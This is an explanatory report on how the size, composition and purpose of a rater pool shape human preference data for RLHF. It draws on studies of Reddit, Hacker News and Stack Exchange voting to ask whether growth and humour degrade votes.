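# How the Size and Makeup of a Rater Pool Affect Human Preference Data

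## What is human preference data, and who supplies it?

Human preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train them partly on these records and also use the records to rank finished models. The people who make these judgments are called raters, and all the raters who contribute to one dataset or score make up a rater pool. A pool may be forty contractors working from written instructions, or everyone who clicked a voting arrow on a web forum.

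A larger pool of raters should average out individual mistakes, but long-standing members of sites such as Reddit and Slashdot often complain that voting got worse as their communities grew, and that jokes crowded out useful posts. Either could happen with the judgments used to train an AI assistant, depending largely on how those judgments enter training and what the developer wanted from them.

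### From a comparison to a trained assistant

After its first stage of training, a language model predicts likely text, which is not the same as answering well. Nobody has written a complete rule for answering well, but Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one. The training method of the same name, usually shortened to RLHF, relies on this difference.

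*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example. A team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

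In that last stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, so any habit it learned from them, good or bad, affects answers they never saw. The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the raters just as heavily.

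Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, recounts. Each answer gets a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

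Reducing preferences to that single number discards a lot of information. Early Anthropic raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training kept only which side won, so a slight preference for A counted as much as a judgment that B was dangerous. The number also combines accuracy, tone, length and format, so it doesn't show why raters preferred an answer. The gap is zero when a pool splits 50-50, whether because everyone is indifferent or because half the raters strongly want A and half strongly want B. The data are also only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the "preferred" one may simply be less wrong.

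### Three sources of judgments

Paid annotators supplied the early published datasets. Developers usually find annotators through outside data companies. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and long written instructions. The buyer often throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what counts as a good answer.

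In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held written conversations with an Anthropic model and at each step chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the worse of the two, so the meaning of a choice depended on the task.

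These raters work mainly for pay, and the terms of the work matter. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions using a web browser, reports that its contractors were paid by the hour rather than by the task, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying. They also completed a paid trial, during which the researchers checked their work by hand. A contractor who wants to keep the job has some reason to guess what the employer would choose.

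Paid pools can now be very large. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Many of these people were holding open-ended conversations or testing safeguards, so the total is not a count of comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models still lists comparison work, which it calls "preference selection", among the jobs of its crowd workers.

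Users of chatbots and public comparison sites are a different kind of rater. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies to their own question and asked which is better. Other products offer only a thumbs up or thumbs down. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one of them. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". In return, visitors get free use of leading models, while the company sells evaluations based on their votes to AI developers, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

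These raters know what they wanted from the answer, while a contractor judging a stranger's prompt can only guess. But nobody has trained or screened them, and a person who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly equipped to notice that a fluent reply is wrong. It is often unclear how much of their feedback is used for training, and developers use some of it only to compare models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as listing data from users "who have opted in" among the training material for its Claude 4 models, which could mean ratings, comparisons or plain conversations.

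Preference data can also come from found votes, which people cast for a site's own purposes and somebody else later reuses. Researchers have built training sets this way from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The voters are forum readers, usually unpaid and self-selected, who see a question with a column of replies beneath it, often with the authors' names and the current scores. They may vote to thank someone, push a useful reply up the page, reward a joke or bury an opponent, but not to train an AI assistant.

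Preference data can also be built from votes, even when the voters didn't compare the replies directly. If one reply has a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 120 and another has 45, the dataset builder records that people preferred the first, though many of the voters may have read only one of them. Of the three sources, votes cost the least per judgment, but they are also the furthest from answering the question a developer would have asked.

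### What "more raters" and "worse data" can mean

The size of a rater pool is the number of raters in it. Its composition is the proportion of each kind of rater, such as experts and novices, regular members and newcomers, or people who want information and people who want entertainment. Size and composition are easy to confuse because they often change together. A forum that grows tenfold by attracting people like its existing members changes only in size. If the newcomers want different things from the old members, its composition changes too, and a shift in its votes may be due entirely to that change rather than to the number of voters.

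Headcount can also mislead when a few raters supply much of the data. *WebGPT* drew on 56 contractors, but the five most active produced around half of it. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors who had produced none of their training data to judge the finished models. These contractors preferred the trained models at about the same rate as the original contractors did. The results therefore did not depend on the particular people hired, though the team cautioned that broader groups of users might judge differently.

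"Worse" needs the same care, because at least three different things can go wrong with preference data.

Some errors in preference data are random. Raters get tired, misread, click the wrong button, or have no opinion and pick something anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this last case to Philip Converse's 1964 report that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that looked close to random. Random error weakens a measured preference without reversing it. In the pool where 73% choose A, replacing a fifth of the votes with coin flips would lower A's share to about 68% and the gap in scores from 1 to a little under 0.8.

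A systematic bias is more serious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistaking longer answers for more helpful ones and preferring fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. If a fifth of the raters always choose B because it is longer, A's share falls to 58%. If two fifths do, it falls to 44%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Recruiting more raters with the same bias only makes the wrong result look more certain.

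Preference data can also accurately record something other than what the developer wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater understands as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Each rater may judge carefully and give the same verdict a month later, so a consistency test would not reveal the problem. Bai and colleagues deliberately let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

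Agreement rates do not distinguish mistakes from differences of taste between raters who all did the job properly. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time in both Ouyang and colleagues' data and *WebGPT*'s, while Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. High agreement does not prove quality either, since raters who share a bias will often agree.

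The three also mix in practice. In two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This does not establish that the new verdicts were right, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume inconsistent raters will cancel each other out.

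### What the raters are for

Whether a rater pool is good depends on why a project consults it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that published projects tend to conflate.

Raters may serve as an *extension* of the designers, who have views about good answers but no time to judge thousands of them. A good rater then chooses as the designers would, and the designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Coyne puts the work of Ouyang and colleagues in this category. They wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

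Raters may instead supply *evidence* about something the designers do not already know. If that is a matter of fact, such as a drug dose, the pool needs people with the relevant knowledge. If it is what a community finds offensive, the pool should resemble the community, and disagreement within it is part of the finding. Coyne classifies the raters used by Bai and colleagues as sources of evidence because the researchers did not select workers for agreement and hoped for some "wisdom of the crowd". This classification fits less closely than in the OpenAI case, because workers invited to define "helpful" for themselves do more than report a fact.

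The last role is *authority*, in which the raters' choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, much as a jury's verdict does. According to Coyne, this requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer who has agreed to be bound by the result. Removing raters because they disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose of this role, although it is ordinary quality control under extension.

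The same example can illustrate all three. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A recommends blotting the stain, then using cold water with a little dish soap. Answer B is just a joke, "Move the sofa." Of 100 raters, 70 prefer B, so the reward model scores it about 0.85 higher than A.

If the raters stand in for a developer who wants advice that removes stains, 70 of them chose the wrong answer, and the developer should correct their labels or rewrite the instructions. A developer building a comic assistant would keep those 70 labels and question the other 30.

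The vote is almost worthless as evidence about how to clean carpets, because most of the raters were probably not answering that question. Asking a few people who know about carpets which method works would be more useful than collecting another thousand votes of the same kind. The vote is good evidence of what this pool enjoys, and the developer should keep the 70-30 split instead of rounding it up to a win for the joke. Whether the result holds for anyone outside the pool depends on who is in it.

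If the vote is treated as authority, the developer cannot set the result aside merely because the joke doesn't remove the stain. But the vote binds the developer only if the 100 voters were a fair selection of the public and the developer had given them the decision to make. Forum voters meet neither condition, because they selected themselves and nobody asked them how an assistant should behave. Their votes can therefore serve as evidence, or as a cheap substitute for the designers' own judgment where the two happen to agree, but hardly as a mandate. If a forum's votes drift toward jokes as it grows, it becomes a worse source for a developer who needs sound cleaning advice, though it remains an accurate source on what its present members like.

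## Do voting communities get worse as they grow?

The belief that communities get worse as they grow is older than Reddit. Every September in the 1980s and early 1990s, Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, received a batch of university students who had just gained access and didn't know its customs. They eventually learned the customs or left. Then, in 1993 and 1994, commercial providers such as America Online began connecting their customers, and newcomers kept arriving all year. Usenet's old members called this the Eternal September. Reddit and Slashdot users later made similar complaints, and *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) describes users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu trying to explain an influx they noticed around the World Cup.

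Growth could plausibly make a voting community worse, because people who join early are likely to care about its subject, while later arrivals may only be passing through and don't yet know the rules. But long-standing members might also complain of a decline because they are bored or have less influence than they used to. Even when a forum has grown and become worse, that is little evidence that growth caused the decline, since the forum may have grown because its content had already changed to appeal to more people.

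### Ten subreddits with a sudden influx

To get around this problem, *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) studied communities that grew because of an outside decision. Reddit consists of subreddits, communities with their own topics and volunteer moderators. In 2013 and 2014, new accounts automatically followed a small default set of subreddits chosen by Reddit's administrators, and logged-out visitors saw the same set. Becoming a default greatly increased a subreddit's audience. r/NotTheOnion grew from 239,805 subscribers just before it became a default in May 2014 to over 3 million a year later.

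The team collected 45.7 million comments, written between 2011 and 2016, from ten subreddits that became defaults in July 2013 or May 2014. For each subreddit, the main comparisons covered the 12 months before the change, a six-month transition, and the 12 months after that. For each month, they measured the average score of comments (not posts) and the share of comments containing phrases such as "shitpost" or "stupid post", which they took as complaints about quality. They also measured monthly topic specificity, which is the distance between the mix of topics in a subreddit's comments and the mix on Reddit as a whole, so a subreddit that became more generic would score lower.

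| Monthly measure | Earlier level in the reference subreddit | Change during transition | Change in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average comment score | 4.88 | -0.35 | +0.30 |
| Comments with a complaint | 1.21% | -0.11 points | -0.10 points |
| Topic specificity | 0.259 | no clear change | no clear change |

Scores dipped and then rose above their old level, complaints became slightly rarer, and the subreddits stayed on topic. The one change that matched the Eternal September story was that people concentrated on a smaller proportion of the posts in months with more active commenters. This result is a correlation across the whole period, whereas the other three compare months before and after the administrators' decision.

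### Why a higher score proves little

Lin and colleagues concluded that the communities had stayed "high-quality". Their measures support something narrower. A score is a sum, so the average depends on how many people vote as well as on what they think:

average score = votes per comment × (2 × share of upvotes - 1)

The average score, upvotes minus downvotes, can rise even as approval falls. With ten votes per comment, 80% of them upvotes, the average is 6. With 20 votes per comment, 70% of them upvotes, it is 8. The dip in average score could likewise occur without a fall in approval, if newcomers commented a lot but voted little and so left fewer votes per comment.

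The later rise may have had nothing to do with becoming a default. Lin and colleagues also found steadily rising scores and slightly falling complaints in r/Facepalm, a subreddit with similar activity that never became a default. They took this as a sign that their findings held more widely, but it also makes the upward trend poor evidence of what an influx does. r/Facepalm had no major dip, so the temporary dip in the new defaults is better evidence for an effect of growth.

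Complaint rates are just as hard to interpret. If newcomers wrote 9% of the comments and never complained, the rate would fall from 1.21% to 1.10%, about as much as it actually did, even if old members complained as often as before. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate old members' complaints or votes from those of newcomers, and that scores may have recovered because newcomers outvoted old members rather than because the comments improved. Topic specificity has a different weakness, which is that a careful review of a novel and a one-line pun about it both count as talk about books.

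The administrators' choices also limit how far the results generalize. They picked subreddits that were already popular and covered subjects with wide appeal, such as television, landscape photographs and simple explanations. A small specialist forum might have fared worse. Subscriber counts can exaggerate how much a community grew. In the year after the change, the number of people commenting each month tripled in r/DataIsBeautiful but fell by 9% in r/Books after an initial jump, so most of the new subscribers there evidently didn't comment. Some may have voted, but nobody outside Reddit could count them.

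Monthly averages also don't show which of two replies to the same question came out ahead, or whether it deserved to, and a developer who reuses existing votes as preference data wants to know both. The averages can stay level even if the winners change completely. The study is therefore good evidence that a surge of subscribers need not ruin a large, moderated forum, but almost no evidence about whether the forum's votes still pick the same replies.

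### How NoSleep coped

Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, had already studied one of the ten subreddits, r/NoSleep, by interviewing 12 participants. People publish horror stories there, and commenters must treat them as true. Even praising an author for a "nice story" breaks the rule, so a newcomer can spoil the effect without meaning any harm. The subreddit took four years to reach 240,000 subscribers, then doubled in less than a month after it became a default. The interviewees mostly thought it had grown without getting worse.

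The interviewees credited the moderators first. The moderators, who numbered about a dozen in May 2014, used a private subreddit to agree on rulings before enforcing them. Ordinary members helped by downvoting comments that broke the illusion until Reddit's interface hid them. Software also flagged likely violations, displayed the rules inside the empty comment box, and limited each author to one story a day.

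The meaning of a vote can depend on the community's rules. On r/NoSleep, a truthful compliment on an author's fiction could get a very low score because it broke the rule that commenters treat every story as true. Anyone who turned those scores into preference data without knowing the rule would train a reward model to score compliments low.

The influx also led the moderators to bar supernatural stories, including ones about demons and vampires, because newcomers kept writing unbelievable ones. Some experienced writers resented losing the freedom, and one told the researchers that he now contributed less. He was the only former member they managed to recruit. People driven away by the influx were the least likely to answer a notice posted in the forum, a problem that Kiene and colleagues acknowledge as survivor bias. They offer their explanations as propositions for others to test, and 12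 people's recollections are not enough to establish which measures mattered.

The interviews still help interpret the larger study. Community leaders interviewed for *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) said that content problems tended to appear as their communities grew, and that they responded with new rules about quality and spam. Because moderators usually respond to growth, Lin and colleagues measured the combined effect of growth and whatever the moderators did about it. The same influx might have had a different effect on a forum whose moderators did nothing.

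### How an average can move when nobody changes

Grouping members by when they joined can reverse an apparent trend. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) analyzed 1.17 billion Reddit comments and 114 million posts from 2007 to 2014, grouping users by the year of their first contribution. Across the whole site, the average comment became 16% shorter between 2009 and 2013, which could look like declining effort. But over the same period, comments by users who had joined in 2008 grew 10% longer, and comments by those who had joined in 2009 grew 6% longer. Comments by later groups also grew longer.

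The site's average comment got shorter even though comments got longer within each year's group of users. This happened because each year's newcomers wrote shorter comments than their predecessors had, and there were far more of them. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Departures don't explain why comments got longer within each group, because the people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner.

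Posting frequency is misleading in the opposite direction. Users with older accounts posted more per month because less active users had already left, not because people became keener with time. Barbosa and colleagues grouped users by how long they eventually stayed and found that they were about as active at the start as they would ever be.

They could not repeat the exercise for votes because Reddit published only the totals, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 100 members of a forum choose between a long answer and a short one, and 30 prefer the short one. Then 300 newcomers arrive, 180 of whom prefer the short one. The short answer now wins by 210 votes to 190, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who sees only the totals cannot tell whether newcomers or changing tastes caused the shift. A developer who also knows when each voter joined can count the two groups' votes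 separately and decide which to use.

Even so, Reddit comments were shorter in 2013 than in 2009, and later arrivals who stayed posted less than early members had. Barbosa and colleagues describe a growing share of "casual" users. Their data cannot establish whether the shorter comments were worse, or why later arrivals wrote less. The newcomers may have been different kinds of people, or they may have copied the short comments they found.

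### What Reddit's voters came to reward

Across Reddit as a whole, votes shifted heavily toward images between 2008 and 2012, when the site was growing exponentially. *Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) examined nearly 59 million posts from that period and sorted the most common link destinations into types such as text, image and video. Images received about 16% of the votes at the start of 2008 and about 85% by the end of 2012, although text and media each made up roughly half of the posts. Links to Blogspot blogs fell from nearly 8% of all submissions to below 1%.

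Over the same years, the average score of a post rose. By that measure the site was steadily improving, although someone who had come for links to long articles would have seen it turn into a picture board. Both judgments may have been right, since the voters were apparently getting what they wanted. This confirms that the average score can stay healthy while what earns votes changes drastically, a possibility that Lin and colleagues' score measure does not rule out.

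Growth may not have caused the change. The image host Imgur, which its founder built for Reddit users, opened in 2009 and made pictures much easier to post. Reddit introduced user-created subreddits in 2008 and closed its original general forum in 2011. Voters can also judge a picture faster than an essay, which would favor pictures in a community of any size. Singer and colleagues make no causal claim, and five years of data from a single site could hardly support one.

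They also surveyed 969 Reddit users, recruited through two subreddits. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% seldom or never posted, while 55% voted often. The sample was self-selected, but it suggests that the people who write on Reddit poorly represent the people who rate. Studies of growth nearly always measure writers, because their names appear on what they write. The rater pool could therefore change a good deal before any change was visible in the comments.

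### Sudden crowds in single subreddits

Members of r/antiwork, a subreddit about labor rights and life without work, complained that people there had once discussed how a society could function without unnecessary labor but now posted screenshots, some of them fake, of text messages in which they quit their jobs. The subreddit gained 330,000 subscribers in two weeks of October 2021, after news outlets began to cover it. Medlar, Liu and Głowacka (2022), in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore*, compared the topics of discussion before, during and after the surge and found no major shift. Quitting, Reddit itself and mental health were the top three topics throughout.

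This result does not clearly refute the old members, because the method could hardly have detected what annoyed them. Medlar and colleagues analysed the topics of the comments only. They left out the posts themselves because so many were images, so the screenshots were missing from the data. The analysis would also have counted a thread about a fake resignation and a thread about a real one as the same topic, "quitting". The study did find a change that fits the complaint fairly well. Before October 2021, people who posted only once in the whole period supplied about as many posts as the most prolific 1% of posters. By July 2022, they supplied almost half of all posts. The average number of comments that heavy and light commenters left on each post hardly changed.

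r/WallStreetBets, a forum for risky stock trading, grew even faster. According to *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023), it went from 1.7 million members to around 8.5 million in January 2021, when its users helped to drive up the price of GameStop shares. Haq, Braud and colleagues (2022), in *Short, Colorful, and Irreverent!*, found that the newcomers differed from long-term users in the length of their posts and their use of emojis, and that their activity followed the share prices closely. Even so, *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) reports that participants' sense of group identity grew despite the constant arrivals, and links this to the success of the trade. New people wrote differently, in other words, but the group didn't dissolve.

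How far such newcomers adapt probably depends on why they came. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compared similar users who did and did not receive upvotes, a quasi-experiment meant to imitate a randomized trial. Upvoted users later broke community norms less often. The effect was stronger for newer accounts, which also later wrote posts more like the upvoted one. This suggests that voting helps turn newcomers into regular members. On r/WallStreetBets, however, new users were less inclined than old ones to choose their next topic based on past feedback, perhaps because people who join to follow a share price have less reason to care what the regulars think.

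Many surges of newcomers end before adaptation becomes an issue. In *Understanding Community Resilience*, Chan, Lambert and colleagues (2024) examined 6,306 posts that reached r/popular, Reddit's front page of trending material. On average, these posts had 70 times as many newcomers as other posts from the same subreddits, 45 times as many comments, and 42 times as many removed comments. Because removals rose roughly in proportion to comments, the typical comment seems to have been no worse, though moderators had far more to do. The effects on the rest of the subreddit lasted about 12 hours.

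Toxic comments show a similar pattern. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) reports that during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, comments in r/PublicFreakout, a forum for videos of public confrontations, rose by 620% and toxic comments by 670%. The share of comments that were toxic therefore rose by only about 7% relative to its previous level, and 82% of the accounts that posted toxic comments had posted there before. The events themselves would have made regular members angrier too, so even that small increase doesn't isolate the effect of a larger crowd.

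More recent work also suggests that newcomers' visits are brief. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2025) examines r/conspiracy in 2019, when the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein put it on Reddit's homepage. People who first posted in the month after his death left sooner than those who arrived in the weeks between his arrest and his death. Their language also stayed less similar to that of established members than the language of earlier arrivals who had come to discuss Epstein, though the differences were small. Established members' posts became markedly less toxic on the day of the death and stayed that way.

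Attanasio and colleagues suggest that old members may have behaved better in front of a larger audience, but stricter moderation could have had the same effect, and they had no data on moderation. They also used only dates to infer who came through the homepage. They counted about 136,000 first-time posters in the five weeks before the death and 97,000 in the month after it, so the later group differed more in how its members arrived than in how many there were.

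### Sites for questions and answers

The strongest evidence of harm from growth comes from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users ask questions, answer them and vote on the answers. Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2017), in *The Size Conundrum*, fitted a model from economics to 156 of these sites, treating questions and answerers as inputs and answers as the product. For the site about academic life the result was:

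answers = 6.93 × questions^0.18 × answerers^0.65

The exponents add up to 0.83. If the numbers of questions and answerers both double, the number of answers grows by a factor of 2^0.83, or about 1.78, so answers per question fall by 11%. Answers per question fell much more steeply on Super User, a site about computers, where a 1% rise in users went with a 0.95% fall. Most sites showed some decline, and on most of those, the share of questions with any answer also fell, as did the share with an answer the asker had accepted.

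Dev and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the community. A fairly stable core of long-term members writes many of the answers, while the average additional user asks more and answers less. Where newcomers answer questions, the pattern can reverse. On the theoretical computer science site, a 1% rise in users was associated with a 0.8% rise in answers per question, but only five sites showed a strong effect of this kind.

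These are correlations within each site over time, so a site's age could explain them as well as its size. Users of Stack Overflow, the network's large programming site, complain that the easy questions have already been asked, which would make later ones harder to answer at any size. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) notes a long rise in unanswered, deleted and moderated questions there and takes it as a sign of falling average quality, though stricter moderators would also delete more. All of these figures show a shortage of answers rather than bad voting. That shortage is a more basic problem for preference data, because a question with only one answer offers nothing to compare it with.

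Stack Overflow is now shrinking. Its users asked 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of 76.5% according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). If size alone makes a community's votes worse, votes on the smaller site should be better. But the people who turned to chatbots were probably not a random sample of users, so comparing votes before and after would again mix a change in size with a change in who was voting.

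## Do voters reward jokes and engaging posts over substance?

The complaint that jokes take over a growing forum combines three claims that need separate evidence: jokes score well, they cause readers to see fewer informative posts than they otherwise would, and this effect grows as more people take part. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a joke and a careful explanation may both get hundreds of upvotes and appear together at the top of a page.

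A high-scoring joke can harm preference data even if forum readers go on to read the explanation ranked below it, because a dataset built from the two posts' scores records the joke as the preferred response.

### The Fluff Principle

Votes could favor jokes and engaging posts over substance even if voters have good taste. *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (Graham, 2009), an essay by the creator of that link-sharing site, argues that on a site run by user votes, "the links that are easiest to judge will take over" unless someone takes measures against it. Graham calls this the Fluff Principle. Judging a new theorem takes work, he says, while judging an amusing cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none because people upvote it without reading it.

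Suppose 1,000 people open a page that lists an essay and a cartoon. Only 100 of them finish the essay, and 90 vote it up and 10 vote it down, for a score of 80. The cartoon takes five seconds to read, so 800 people vote on it, 480 up and 320 down, for a score of 160. The cartoon's score is twice the essay's, even though only 60% of its voters liked it, compared with 90% for the essay. The cartoon also collects its votes while the essay's readers are still reading, which gives it a head start on any site that promotes new items with many votes.

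This advantage exists because voters choose what to judge. A paid annotator who must compare two answers can't vote on the short one and ignore the long one, although a tired annotator may skim. The Fluff Principle is therefore a bigger worry for found votes than for comparisons that a developer commissions.

Growth alone doesn't change the result either. If 10,000 people of the same kind visit the page, the scores become 800 and 1,600, and the order stays the same. Growth helps the cartoon only if something else also changes, such as newcomers being less willing to read essays, or so many new posts arriving that everyone has less time for each.

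Weekday visitors to Graham's site, Hacker News, rose from about 1,600 to about 22,000 in two years, yet he thought the front page still had roughly the stories it would have had at the start. He had expected to have to give some users' votes more weight, but never needed to. He wasn't sure why. Perhaps only the more thoughtful users bothered to submit and upvote links, or perhaps newcomers learned from the front page what kind of link belonged there.

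The site also had editors, who removed empty rants and toned down provocative titles, and its rules banned kitten pictures and political diatribes. Graham's experience is therefore weak evidence of how the site would have turned out with voting alone. His principle is also hard to refute, because it allows for "specific measures", so when a site doesn't fill with fluff, anyone can credit its moderators.

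Comments worried Graham more than links. He suspected that the typical comment had become somewhat worse, and he thought dumb jokes were more dangerous than long but mistaken arguments, which he considered rare. A short comment has little room for information, so its writer tries to be funny instead, and other people reply with more jokes. A bad joke sets the tone for the comments around it, whereas a bad link doesn't make the next one worse. Graham read the site every day, so his opinion is informed, but he gives figures only for traffic and none for jokes or the votes they received.

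### What predicts a high score

Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, looked for the features of popular comments in 11 subreddits. They collected about 582,000 comments from six months of 2013 and measured dozens of properties of each, including emotional tone, reading difficulty and relevance to the post. They then compared the top tenth of comments by score with the bottom half.

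Horne and colleagues found that relevance was the only property associated with higher scores in all 11 subreddits, even r/4chan, which they describe as a community of trolls with very little moderation. In r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/science, high-scoring comments also used more objective language. In the expert communities, high-scoring comments relied less on the forum's most common words. The researchers suggest that the low-scoring comments may have been full of stale memes and jokes, but this is a guess because they did not measure humor.

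These results are weak evidence against the idea that voters ignore substance. The researchers measured relevance by how close the five rarest words in the post were in meaning to the five rarest in the comment. A comment that merely repeats the post would score well, and so would a pun on its subject. The researchers also show the strength of each association only as a shade of color, scaled separately for each subreddit, so readers can't tell whether relevance mattered more to historians than to trolls.

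They trained models to pick the highest-scoring comment in a thread. They used only threads with at least five comments, so random guessing would succeed at most 20% of the time.

| Subreddit | Top comment found from tone and timing | Top comment found from relevance and timing |
|---|---|---|
| r/worldpolitics | 72% | 49% |
| r/todayilearned | 71% | 65% |
| r/AskHistorians | 67% | 44% |
| r/science | 50% | 50% |
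| r/askscience | 41% | 25% |
| r/AskReddit | 25% | 25% |

Tone predicted the winner at least as well as relevance in each of these subreddits, but tone here covers 21 measures, including objective and analytic language, while relevance is a single number. The result therefore may not mean that voters respond more to how a comment sounds than to what it is about. The percentages also call for caution, because a comparison model that used only timing had a success rate of exactly zero in every subreddit. Guessing would do better, so something was probably wrong with that model. An earlier study by Jaech and colleagues, which used language features in six subreddits, found the top comment only 26.6% of the time.

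One finding complicates the Fluff Principle. Some subreddits display a badge, called flair, beside a user's name, and in the science and history forums moderators award it for expertise. Fewer than 4% of users in those forums had flair, yet their comments often finished first. Horne and colleagues speculate that flair helps voters recognize experts quickly. If they are right, a site can make expertise easy to see, so the content that is easiest to judge need not be fluff. But the experts may simply have written better comments that would have won without the badge.

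### Funny versions of the same comment

A Reddit upvote doesn't record why someone gave it, whereas Slashdot moderators choose a label such as "Funny" or "Informative". Researchers studying whether humor earns votes on Reddit therefore have to identify the humor themselves. Park, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *VALUESCOPE* for 13 subreddits about science, finance, politics and gender, using comments from 2019 to 2023.

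They first had GPT-4 pick the funnier of two comments, for 1,250 pairs on each topic, and then trained a smaller model to make the same judgment. On the science forums, the smaller model agreed with human annotators on 93% of test pairs. A comment's humor rating was the share of other comments judged less funny.

For each subreddit, they then trained a second model to predict a comment's score from its text, the post's title and the time. Finally, they had a language model rewrite existing comments in five versions, from very serious to very humorous, while trying to preserve the meaning. They used the difference in predicted score between the original and the rewrite to estimate how much the community liked the added humor.

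By this measure, all four finance subreddits preferred humorous comments to serious ones, and r/wallstreetbets clearly disliked seriousness. More surprisingly, r/askscience, which is strictly moderated and bans jokes, favored humorous comments more strongly than either r/asksciencediscussion, a looser forum on similar subjects, or r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience. Park and colleagues show the size of this difference only as a curve on a plot.

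The researchers also looked for the single level of humor that would earn the most votes on r/askscience, and found that voters there preferred serious comments, as the forum's rules would suggest. This seems to contradict the earlier finding. Both findings could be true if very serious and very funny comments each did better than those in between, but the researchers don't reconcile them.

The forum's moderation may explain the preference for humor. Moderators on r/askscience delete jokes, and Park and colleagues left deleted comments out of their data. The funny comments the model learned from were therefore mostly ones the moderators had allowed, probably because they also answered the question. The researchers suggest that a comment that is funny and follows the rules will usually be a good one. The result is weak evidence of how r/askscience users would vote on ordinary jokes if moderators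 stopped removing them.

The rewriting limits the result in a similar way. A humorous rewrite of the earlier advice on wine stains would still tell the reader to blot the carpet, but with a quip about the party. The experiment therefore tests whether voters prefer a funny answer to a plain one with the same content, not whether they prefer a joke such as "Move the sofa" to an actual answer.

A model scored the rewritten comments in place of human voters, and it was only moderately accurate. Given two real comments from r/askscience, it picked the higher-scoring one 62.9% of the time from the text alone, 65.1% with the post's title added, and 71.9% when it also had the posting times. A small change of tone affects only the text, which was a fairly weak guide to the score.

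The same people also behave differently in different forums. Users who commented on both r/askscience and r/shittyaskscience were much more humorous in the parody forum, the largest shift in humor between any two forums in the study. Similarly, Graham noticed in 2009 that people posted an angry version of a comment on Reddit and a milder one on Hacker News. A forum full of jokes may have the same kinds of members as a serious one, but different expectations.

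Jokes can score well, at least in forums that welcome them, and adding humor to a sound answer may help even in some forums that don't. But neither study tracked whether useful comments lost readers to jokes.

### Engagement and what people say they want

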